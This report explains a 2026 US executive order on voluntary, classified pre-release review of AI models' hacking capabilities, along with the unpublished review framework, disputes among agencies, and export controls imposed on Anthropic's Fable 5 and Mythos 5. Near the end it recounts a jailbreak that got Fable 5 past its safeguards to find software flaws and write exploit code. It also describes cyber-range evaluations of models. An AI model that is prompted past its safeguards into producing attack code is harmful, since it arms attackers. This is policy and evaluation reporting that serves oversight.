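# Unpublished US government criteria for reviewing AI models before release, and how companies plan around them

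## What is pre-release review, and how did it begin in the United States?

Pre-release review is government examination of an AI model before its developer releases it to partners or the public. In the United States it began in 2024, when two companies agreed to let a small federal institute test their models. It took its present form on 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, developers of the most capable models can choose to give federal agencies up to 30 days' access, and the agencies judge how well the models could break into computer systems. The tests are classified, and so is the threshold, the level of capability at which a model falls under the procedure. The written procedure, known as the framework, is not classified, but the White House showed it only to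 invited companies, in August 2026, and declined to publish it.

### What a test of hacking ability involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term has no fixed technical meaning, and the models it covers change every few months. The American developers mentioned most often in 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their models read and write code well, which makes them useful to both programmers and hackers.

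Hacking takes two skills that public debate tends to treat as one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes discovering a vulnerability, or finding a weak spot in a program, from developing an exploit, or working out the exact input that uses the weak spot to cause a crash or take control of the machine.

The clearest public account of the testing comes from Britain, where the AI Security Institute, a government body, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview is the Anthropic model that set off the events of 2026. In the simpler tasks, called capture-the-flag, the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. A cyber range is closer to a real attack because the model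 must chain dozens of steps together across a simulated network of many machines. The institute's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a corporate network, and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Such scores depend a good deal on the test setup. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), so a higher token limit would probably have raised its score. The AI Security Institute later reported that a newer snapshot of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a range that the earlier snapshot could not. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does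 not show that a model could get into a well-guarded system. Anyone who sets a threshold for cyber capability has to decide which snapshot to test, how many tokens to allow and what defences to include. In the United States, those decisions are presumably part of the classified benchmarks.

Pre-release review matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor use, block some requests and withdraw the model, which makes a mistaken release partly reversible. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer cannot monitor or recall those copies, and a skilled user can train away their safeguards, so the review is the last chance to fix or withhold the model.

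### Voluntary, classified, released

A review is mandatory if the law forbids release without it, and voluntary if a developer can decline and still release lawfully. The order's review is voluntary, since the text disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This settles only the legal status of this one procedure, and a government has other ways to press a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model in the same month the order was signed.

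Classified information is information that the government has formally marked as secret on national security grounds. People need a clearance to see it, and passing it on can be a crime. A document that is merely unpublished is one that its holder has chosen not to release. Officials can show it to anyone or publish it at any time without declassifying anything. The order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" but does not describe the framework as classified, so officials chose to keep the framework from the public without the order requiring it.

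The word "release" causes the most confusion in news coverage. Developers now often give a powerful model to selected partners, such as banks or makers of security software, well before they sell it to everyone. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an NPR report, described the government's 30 days as coming before release to the public, and so did the Associated Press. Under the order, the 30 days come before the date on which the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which may be weeks or months before the public release.

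### From the AI Safety Institute to Mythos

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to the creation of the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The Congressional Research Service points out that they also did not provide for any public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. The practice of keeping test results between a company and the government therefore predates the 2026 order.

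Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became CAISSI in 2026. Observers expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, but it kept testing models, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

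On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not put on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had anything comparable.

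Anthropic made the decision itself, and no law required it. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, says that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, did not require it either. Government bodies were among the outside groups that tested the model beforehand, and Anthropic mentioned "ongoing discussions" with US officials, but it did not say that they had asked for the restriction.

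The case for alarm was strong on writing exploits and weaker on finding vulnerabilities, and some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. It found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a margin of error of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Epoch AI was much less sure about finding vulnerabilities, because Anthropic had also supported the search with up to $100 million of free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

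The government acted before that analysis came out in June. Soon after the April announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting, as O'Brien (2026) recounts in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one weeks later*. The government was then in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, so officials had reason to dislike the company whose model had prompted the new policy.

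### The contest over who would lead

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements with CAISI, and that it had renegotiated the earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reported more than 40 evaluations so far, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which makes sense because testers can learn little about whether a model is able to hack if it refuses to try. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

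Six days later the announcement was no longer on the department's website. The link led first to an error page and later to CAISI's home page, according to Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters report. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered questions about it. The announcement was removed during a dispute over which part of the government should test AI models, but the timing is the only evidence that the two are connected.

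CAISI's rival was the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office that Congress created in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy. The Washington Post reported, in a passage reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, that ONCD proposed putting a large centre for evaluating new models in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Officials at the Commerce Department, which already had a centre for this, opposed the idea. According to two sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, ONCD was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead testing of models for use by federal, state and local governments. Either plan would have moved work from a civilian standards agency towards the security services.

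The Treasury also wanted a role. Bessent worried that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure, according to Politico reporting that Frazier (2026) cites in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*. Frazier, a legal scholar, partly blames the design of Cairncross's office (ONCD), which has about 85 staff and few powers that do not depend on the president's confidence in its director. The dispute continued after an order was signed. In mid-June, Axios reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) that Cairncross was complaining that the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent's side complained that Cairncross lacked urgency.

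### The draft that Trump did not sign

In early May the administration suggested making review compulsory, then backed away. The draft order later described to industry officials made review voluntary and allowed it to start up to 90 days before release, according to E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. The White House invited company leaders to a signing on Thursday 21 May but canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on flights, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026).

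Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The rest of the explanation for the cancellation comes almost entirely from unnamed people. In most accounts, David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, called the president and argued that companies were already cooperating, that review would slow them down, and that a voluntary system could one day become compulsory. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk publicly denied lobbying against the order and said he did not know what was in it, as The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported. The industry was not united. OpenAI supported the order, a person familiar with the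 matter told Semafor.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the cancellation would work against its supporters' own goals. They argued that the government would still get access to unreleased models, through back channels and on conditions that officials set case by case. They granted that a 90-day wait was a real burden for a company in a race, and that a secret benchmark combined with a say over early access would let officials favor some companies over others.

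The draft was under consideration again within two weeks. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles worked with Bessent and Cairncross to revive it, and executives at several of the largest AI firms told officials that their models were only getting more powerful and that the matter could not wait forever. Trump approved a new version on the evening of Monday 1 June and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

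Very little had changed from the full draft that leaked in May, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduced. The government's period of access fell from 90 days to 30. A source told Axios for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that Sacks had secured the shorter period and the framework's voluntary status, and that he and a White House economic official had pushed for the clause ruling out compulsory licensing. This account can be only partly right about those last two weeks, because the May draft already called the framework voluntary and contained the same licensing clause, word for word. Sacks may have won those points earlier.

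The other substantive change gave the Commerce Department a cabinet-level consulting role. The draft had those writing the benchmarks and framework consult the director of NIST, while the signed order has them consult the Secretary of Commerce through that director. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency remained responsible for the benchmarks and framework, and the director of the NSA kept the power to decide which models the order covers.

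## What do the order and the unpublished framework say, and who decides?

Almost everything in the order about pre-release review is in section 3, which is about 300 words long. The official text in the Federal Register gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to produce a classified way of measuring models and a voluntary procedure for reviewing them. The departments were the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the director of the NSA; and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The public has seen neither the measurement method nor the review procedure, so section 3 is still the firmest evidence of how the review is supposed to work.

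### The tests and the decision

Section 3(a) requires a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The threshold is presumably a score, or a combination of scores, on a set of test tasks. The order doesn't give a number or a proxy for one, such as model size or training cost. It also limits the tests to cyber capabilities, so a model whose only danger was that it could help someone build a biological weapon would not qualify. The agencies must "maintain" the process as well as develop it, which lets them change the tests as models improve, and nothing requires them to announce a change.

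The Congressional Research Service told Congress in July that the order doesn't specify who should do the technical work of building the benchmarks, or with what resources. The order provides no new money. Building hard cyber tests takes specialists and computing power, so these gaps could affect their quality.

The White House fact sheet released on the day of signing, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs slightly from the order. It describes a process "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that developers would run the tests themselves. Section 3(a) of the order provides only for the agencies "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order is the legal text, so its wording governs. Developers who could run the tests themselves could find out early how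 their models measure up, instead of waiting for whatever the agencies choose to tell them.

The director of the NSA makes the determination, which is the decision that a particular model is above the threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, but does not need their agreement. The order sets no deadline for a determination, does not require the director to give reasons and provides no appeal.

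In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised this arrangement because the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the director's role under the order, which makes the benchmarks and threshold a joint task of three departments. But the NSA probably dominates in practice, because it has a great deal of expertise in testing hacking tools and the Treasury has little. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the evaluation standards while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already hold defense contracts and do not depend on AI developers for money. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost.

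Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued on the day of signing that a company cannot avoid a determination by staying out of the program. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes his post: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order's text supports him, since nothing in section 3(a) makes testing depend on the developer's consent. But the NSA needs access to a model to test it. It can get access to any model already on sale, though too late for a pre-release review. For an unreleased model, it would need the developer's help or would have to guess from the model's predecessors. Koopman's warning therefore applies mainly to released models, and the order itself attaches no penalty to the label.

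### What a developer can opt into

Section 3(b) describes everything in the framework as something developers "would be able to" do. They could ask the government whether a model still under development is covered, then give the government access to a covered model and work with it to choose the trusted partners who get the model next.

A developer can make the request before training is finished, so it can learn whether its model is covered before promising customers a release date. But a model's abilities can change considerably late in development, and the order does not specify whether an early answer still holds for the finished model.

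The government gets access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to sell it to everyone from 1 May, the government's window opens on 30 January at the earliest and ends on 1 March. Much of the press coverage would put that window in April. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune report, placed the 30 days before public release, and Breaking Defense reported that the government and the partners would share the same 30 days before public release. The Congressional Research Service described the sequence correctly.

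The mistake matters because a developer with a long partner stage has to have a model ready for officials months before its public launch. The public may also get a different version from the one officials tested, because developers often keep adjusting a model while partners use it. Section 3 does not provide for testing the model again. If a developer skips the partner stage, the two dates presumably coincide, though the order does not cover that case.

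Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. Some industry officials had pushed for a limit of 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. David Sacks, who had fought the 90-day version, called the cut to 30 "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. That holds if a developer would have spent those weeks on its own testing anyway, but a company that could otherwise release its model as soon as it was ready would still lose up to a month.

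The order attaches conditions to the government's access, and the framework has to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Developers may care most about use, because the NSA is a potential customer as well as an examiner. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA was already trying out versions of Mythos on military networks and testing its ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting that Defense One relayed. A rule on use could stop the agency from using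 a model in operations when it had received that model for testing, but nobody outside the process knows whether the framework contains such a rule.

The choice of trusted partners is the least developed part of section 3. The developer and the government "collaborate" on the choice, but the order has no provision for disagreement. The purpose is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", which suggests that the partners would include banks, utilities and software makers. Section 2 also directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. A determination can therefore bring a model to defenders sooner, as well as mark it as dangerous. But the order contains no criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner. In August it was unclear whether a foreign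 government could, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### What the licensing disclaimer covers

Section 3(c) is narrower than most summaries suggest. It bars anyone from interpreting "this section" as authorising a mandatory licensing or approval process. Defense One wrote that the order "explicitly prohibits" such a process, but a prohibition would bind officials whichever power they were using. Section 3(c) does not affect powers that come from elsewhere, and section 5 expressly preserves the authority that agencies already have by law. The White House fact sheet obscured this limit by omitting the words "in this section".

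Section 5 adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If a company believed that review was compulsory in practice, it could not sue under section 3(c) alone and would need to rely on some other law.

The order also does not require the agencies to approve the model, reject it, write a report or ask for repairs when the 30 days end. Section 3 gives officials no power to decide which frontier models can be released, although Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, has described the framework as a way of evaluating that. If officials are alarmed by what they find, they have to either persuade the developer to hold the model back or use a different legal power.

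### Three layers of secrecy

Reports that the government is keeping "the criteria" secret run together three kinds of information that have different legal positions.

The test items and the threshold are classified because the order requires it. The word "classified" in section 3(a) strictly describes the benchmarking process, but the threshold is a point on the benchmark scale, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* also treats the threshold as classified.

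The framework is unclassified, but the White House has chosen not to publish it. An official confirmed this to Axios on 3 August, saying that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order does not require publication. Only any passages that drew on the classified tests would need to be declassified before the framework could be published.

It is harder to tell who can see the results for a particular model, including whether it is covered, how it scored and what weaknesses the testers found. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so even the company that built a model has no guarantee of seeing its score. Senator Ted Budd's June letter to the administration, *CAISI Letter* (2026), read the order as letting the NSA's director decide what to share. The order's sentence on sharing does not name anyone,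 and the decision could equally belong to all three departments. Results from the classified benchmarks are probably classified too, since a detailed score would reveal something about the tests. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, also ran tests that were not secret and used to publish some results. Officials told it to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

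The arguments over secrecy are easier to judge one layer at a time. Developers could train their models on a published test question, which could spoil the test, but publishing a rule that officials must keep access logs would not have that effect.

### What leaked in August

Invited companies went through the framework with White House staff on 4 August, and descriptions of it soon reached reporters. Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest description, based on several people briefed on the meetings. Its exact wording deserves some caution, because those people may not have attended the meetings and the account relies on their memory or notes.

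The best-supported detail is that the framework covers only closed models. Axios attributed this to its sources, and POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributed it to three people familiar with the policy. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported as fact that the White House had told major developers this, and Defense One did the same later in the month. None of these reports names an official who confirmed it, and the outlets may share some sources. But the accounts agree, and they fit what National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference in Las Vegas that same day, which was that he wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth".

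The framework introduced the exclusion of open models. The order refers to "AI models" throughout and does not distinguish between open and closed ones. The exclusion exempts from review the models that a developer cannot recall after release. POLITICO reported that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones, so the immediate effect on the review may be small, but that reason weakens as open models improve. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. It is unclear what happens to a model that its developer first offers as a closed service and later makes available for download.

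According to Axios' sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Only Axios reported this, though from multiple sources. The definition fits oddly with the order, which bases coverage on a measured level of cyber capability, because a national security risk could be many things besides hacking. "State-of-the-art" is also a relative standard, so a model could stop meeting it because a competitor released something better, even if the model was still just as dangerous.

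Two explanations are plausible. The loose words may stand in for something the classified threshold spells out, in which case the unclassified framework could hardly define them without revealing the threshold. Or the drafters may have wanted room to decide case by case. The leaks do not settle which explanation is right. The difference matters to developers because the first implies a fixed line they cannot see, while under the second there may be no fixed line.

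The security rules also come from Axios alone. Models under review would sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who had used them. These details are easy to believe because the order told the agencies to write rules on cybersecurity and insider risk, and such rules ordinarily include measures like these. They also address the Congressional Research Service's warning that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems would create a target for attackers. The leaked details don't include where the model would be. Officials could use it through the developer's own service, or the government could hold a copy of the model's parameters on its own machines. A thief who got into the government's system would gain far more in the second case.

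Axios also reports that during the 30 days "employees would be limited from accessing models", which could mean the government's employees or the developer's. Limiting government employees' access would be a routine precaution against leaks and misuse. If the rule covers the developer's employees, the company would have to restrict its own staff's use of its newest model for up to a month. That would be a much larger concession than lending the model to the government, because AI companies use their own models heavily for programming and research. The order's phrase "insider-risk" fits either reading, but it appears in a list of conditions on the government's access, which slightly favors government employees.

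Under the last reported rule, various administration officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. This need not conflict with section 3(a), since the NSA's director could still make the determination while others examined the model or helped choose partners. But developers would have no obvious person to ask when agencies disagree.

Axios added that companies "were reportedly encouraged" to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. This sounds like advice given at the meeting and may not be in the document. Testing an almost finished model gives more reliable results, but the advice fits poorly with the order's timetable, because the 30 days come before the partner stage, when a public version may still be some way off. Sources also expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

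### Who runs the review

Under the order, three departments write the rules and the NSA's director applies them. Section 3 gives the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) only a consulting role, though ONCD led the drafting and the briefings for industry. The order does not mention CAISI, and it mentions CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only as the channel through which the departments consult the Secretary of Commerce.

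Yet CAISI had the testing agreements with developers and much of the government's civilian expertise. It kept testing models over the summer, according to two sources in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but nobody in the government or at the companies was legally required to act on the results. In late August, CNN reported that officials were still divided over who should do the testing. Some preferred the NSA, which already worked with CAISI. Others said that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules for handling sensitive information would complicate the work. That was almost four weeks after the framework's deadline, so the document had evidently not settled the question to everyone's satisfaction.

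CAISI also lost two directors between April and July. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and removed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, less than two weeks before the framework was due. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). It said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would become acting director, according to the Daily Signal (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

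By October it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent director. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

A change in the centre's reporting line may matter more. On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. A White House official had told The Information that the reason was poor coordination with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said that Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage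 the centre. If so, the invitation came at about the time Cairncross's office was proposing a rival testing centre elsewhere in the government.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, cites two former government officials. They said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story did not name. The two former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The Information and the Associated Press both describe the White House taking closer control, but The Information, citing current officials, described a planned move of three people, while the Associated Press described an informal arrangement for staff who still belong to Commerce.

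An informal reporting line is harder to oversee than a formal one. On an organisation chart, CAISI's findings go to Raman and then to Lutnick, so a congressional committee would know whom to question. If staff also answer to a White House office, that office could ask for changes before anyone else sees a finding. Critics told the Associated Press that results might be softened to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CNN reported a budget of less than $15 million and a staff of roughly 30.

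In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar", with the task of coordinating federal work on AI. Section 3 gives the Director of National Intelligence no role by name, and the appointment did not amend it. Formal roles have not reliably shown who gets involved, however. According to Axios, Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in June, although he did not directly oversee AI testing. The NSA's director has the authority to determine that a model is covered, but public reporting does not establish who decides what the government does next.

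### Where the framework stands in December 2026

The framework still appears to be unpublished. A White House official told Axios on 3 August that it "was complete by the deadline", after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini, writing the next day, called the text that companies reviewed a "current draft" and thought it unclear whether it was final. Both descriptions can be accurate if the agencies met their deadline with a text they still expected to change. No later report describes a revised version. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) treated the framework as finished but unreleased.

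Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and the government handed over 132 pages in September. The group shared them with Marcus (2026), who published *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* with the subtitle "Very partly". In early November, ONCD sent the group a letter declining to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That refusal is the latest firm evidence of the framework's status, and it suggests that the 132 pages did not include the full text. Most of what the public knows about the rules still comes from the August leaks.

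It is also unclear how much developers use the framework. The White House would not say in August when companies would start, and Kosiba's remarks at the end of that month did not establish that any developer had submitted a model through it. The government can also test models without it. Before the framework was complete, officials worked with OpenAI ahead of GPT-5.6's release on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. A report that the government tested a model before release is therefore not evidence that the developer used the framework, or that the NSA's director had determined that the model was covered.

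In September Trump also asked leading AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact based on what he called "tremendous self-policing". The pact is separate from the framework, and the administration has not explained how it will check whether companies comply.

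## How can a voluntary review end in a restriction?

The order disclaims licensing, but section 5 of the text the White House published leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including export controls. The Commerce Department used those controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, and Anthropic took its two newest models offline worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, without any legal order.

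### How Commerce can control one company's model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations include a published list of controlled items, but BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a confidential written notice that the company now needs a license to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that usually comes before a new regulation. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

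A letter also needs less agreement inside the government than a license. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not need their sign-off and that the letter to Anthropic had no interagency review.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither ground depends on the order's classified benchmarks, which the agencies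 still had until August to produce.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that Commerce has controlled exports of some software, such as encryption tools, for decades. Treating the use of a hosted AI model as an export was new. The regulations already count some releases of technology inside the United States as "deemed exports". For example, if a company in California releases controlled technology to an engineer from India who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to India. The directive applied the same idea to anyone who typed a prompt into Anthropic's service.

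The directive barred only foreign users, but it led to a worldwide shutdown because a hosted service cannot easily tell them from Americans. A network address or a payment card may suggest which country a user is in, but it does not establish citizenship, and the directive covered a Canadian student in Boston as well as a customer in Berlin. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. If it had kept the models running for Americans, it would have risked a violation with every user it had not checked, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. A developer could perhaps build nationality checks with a few months' notice, so the shutdown was partly a result of how little warning Commerce gave.

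### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with several layers of safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for dangerous hacking help. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

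According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards before launch. An anonymous person close to the company said in a report carried by Dawn that the government had approved the deployment. That claim comes from a single source and conflicts with the White House's later position that it does not grant approvals.

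Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). This requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but kept its older models available.

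Two accounts of the reason emerged afterwards. Both begin with researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The administration said this was a serious danger that Anthropic had refused to address. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks said that officials had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business summarized the official view in its headline, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither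 confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

Anthropic says the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. The company later tested other models on the same material, and all of them, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the claim is specific enough for a government laboratory to check. If it is correct, an attacker could have got the same help from models already on sale. The jailbreak would still have been worrying if it also worked on harder problems, where Fable 5 could do what other models could not. Anthropic says it exposed no such ability, and the government has published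 no evidence to the contrary in its letters or in Kessler's testimony.

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, without a license. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick could change the list "at any time" and adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed. Fable 5 remained restricted. The letter also let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. The directive had barred them from using it for the previous two weeks, although Rozenshtein had warned that some of them might be the researchers needed to fix it.

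A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the license requirement for both models, 18 days after it began. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which covers exports, re-exports and deemed exports. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned for a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other US and foreign partners. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the legal control ended.

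Anthropic changed its safeguards and promised closer cooperation in return for being allowed to offer its models again. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is hard to reconcile with the worldwide ban if the ban was based on weaknesses in the old safeguards.

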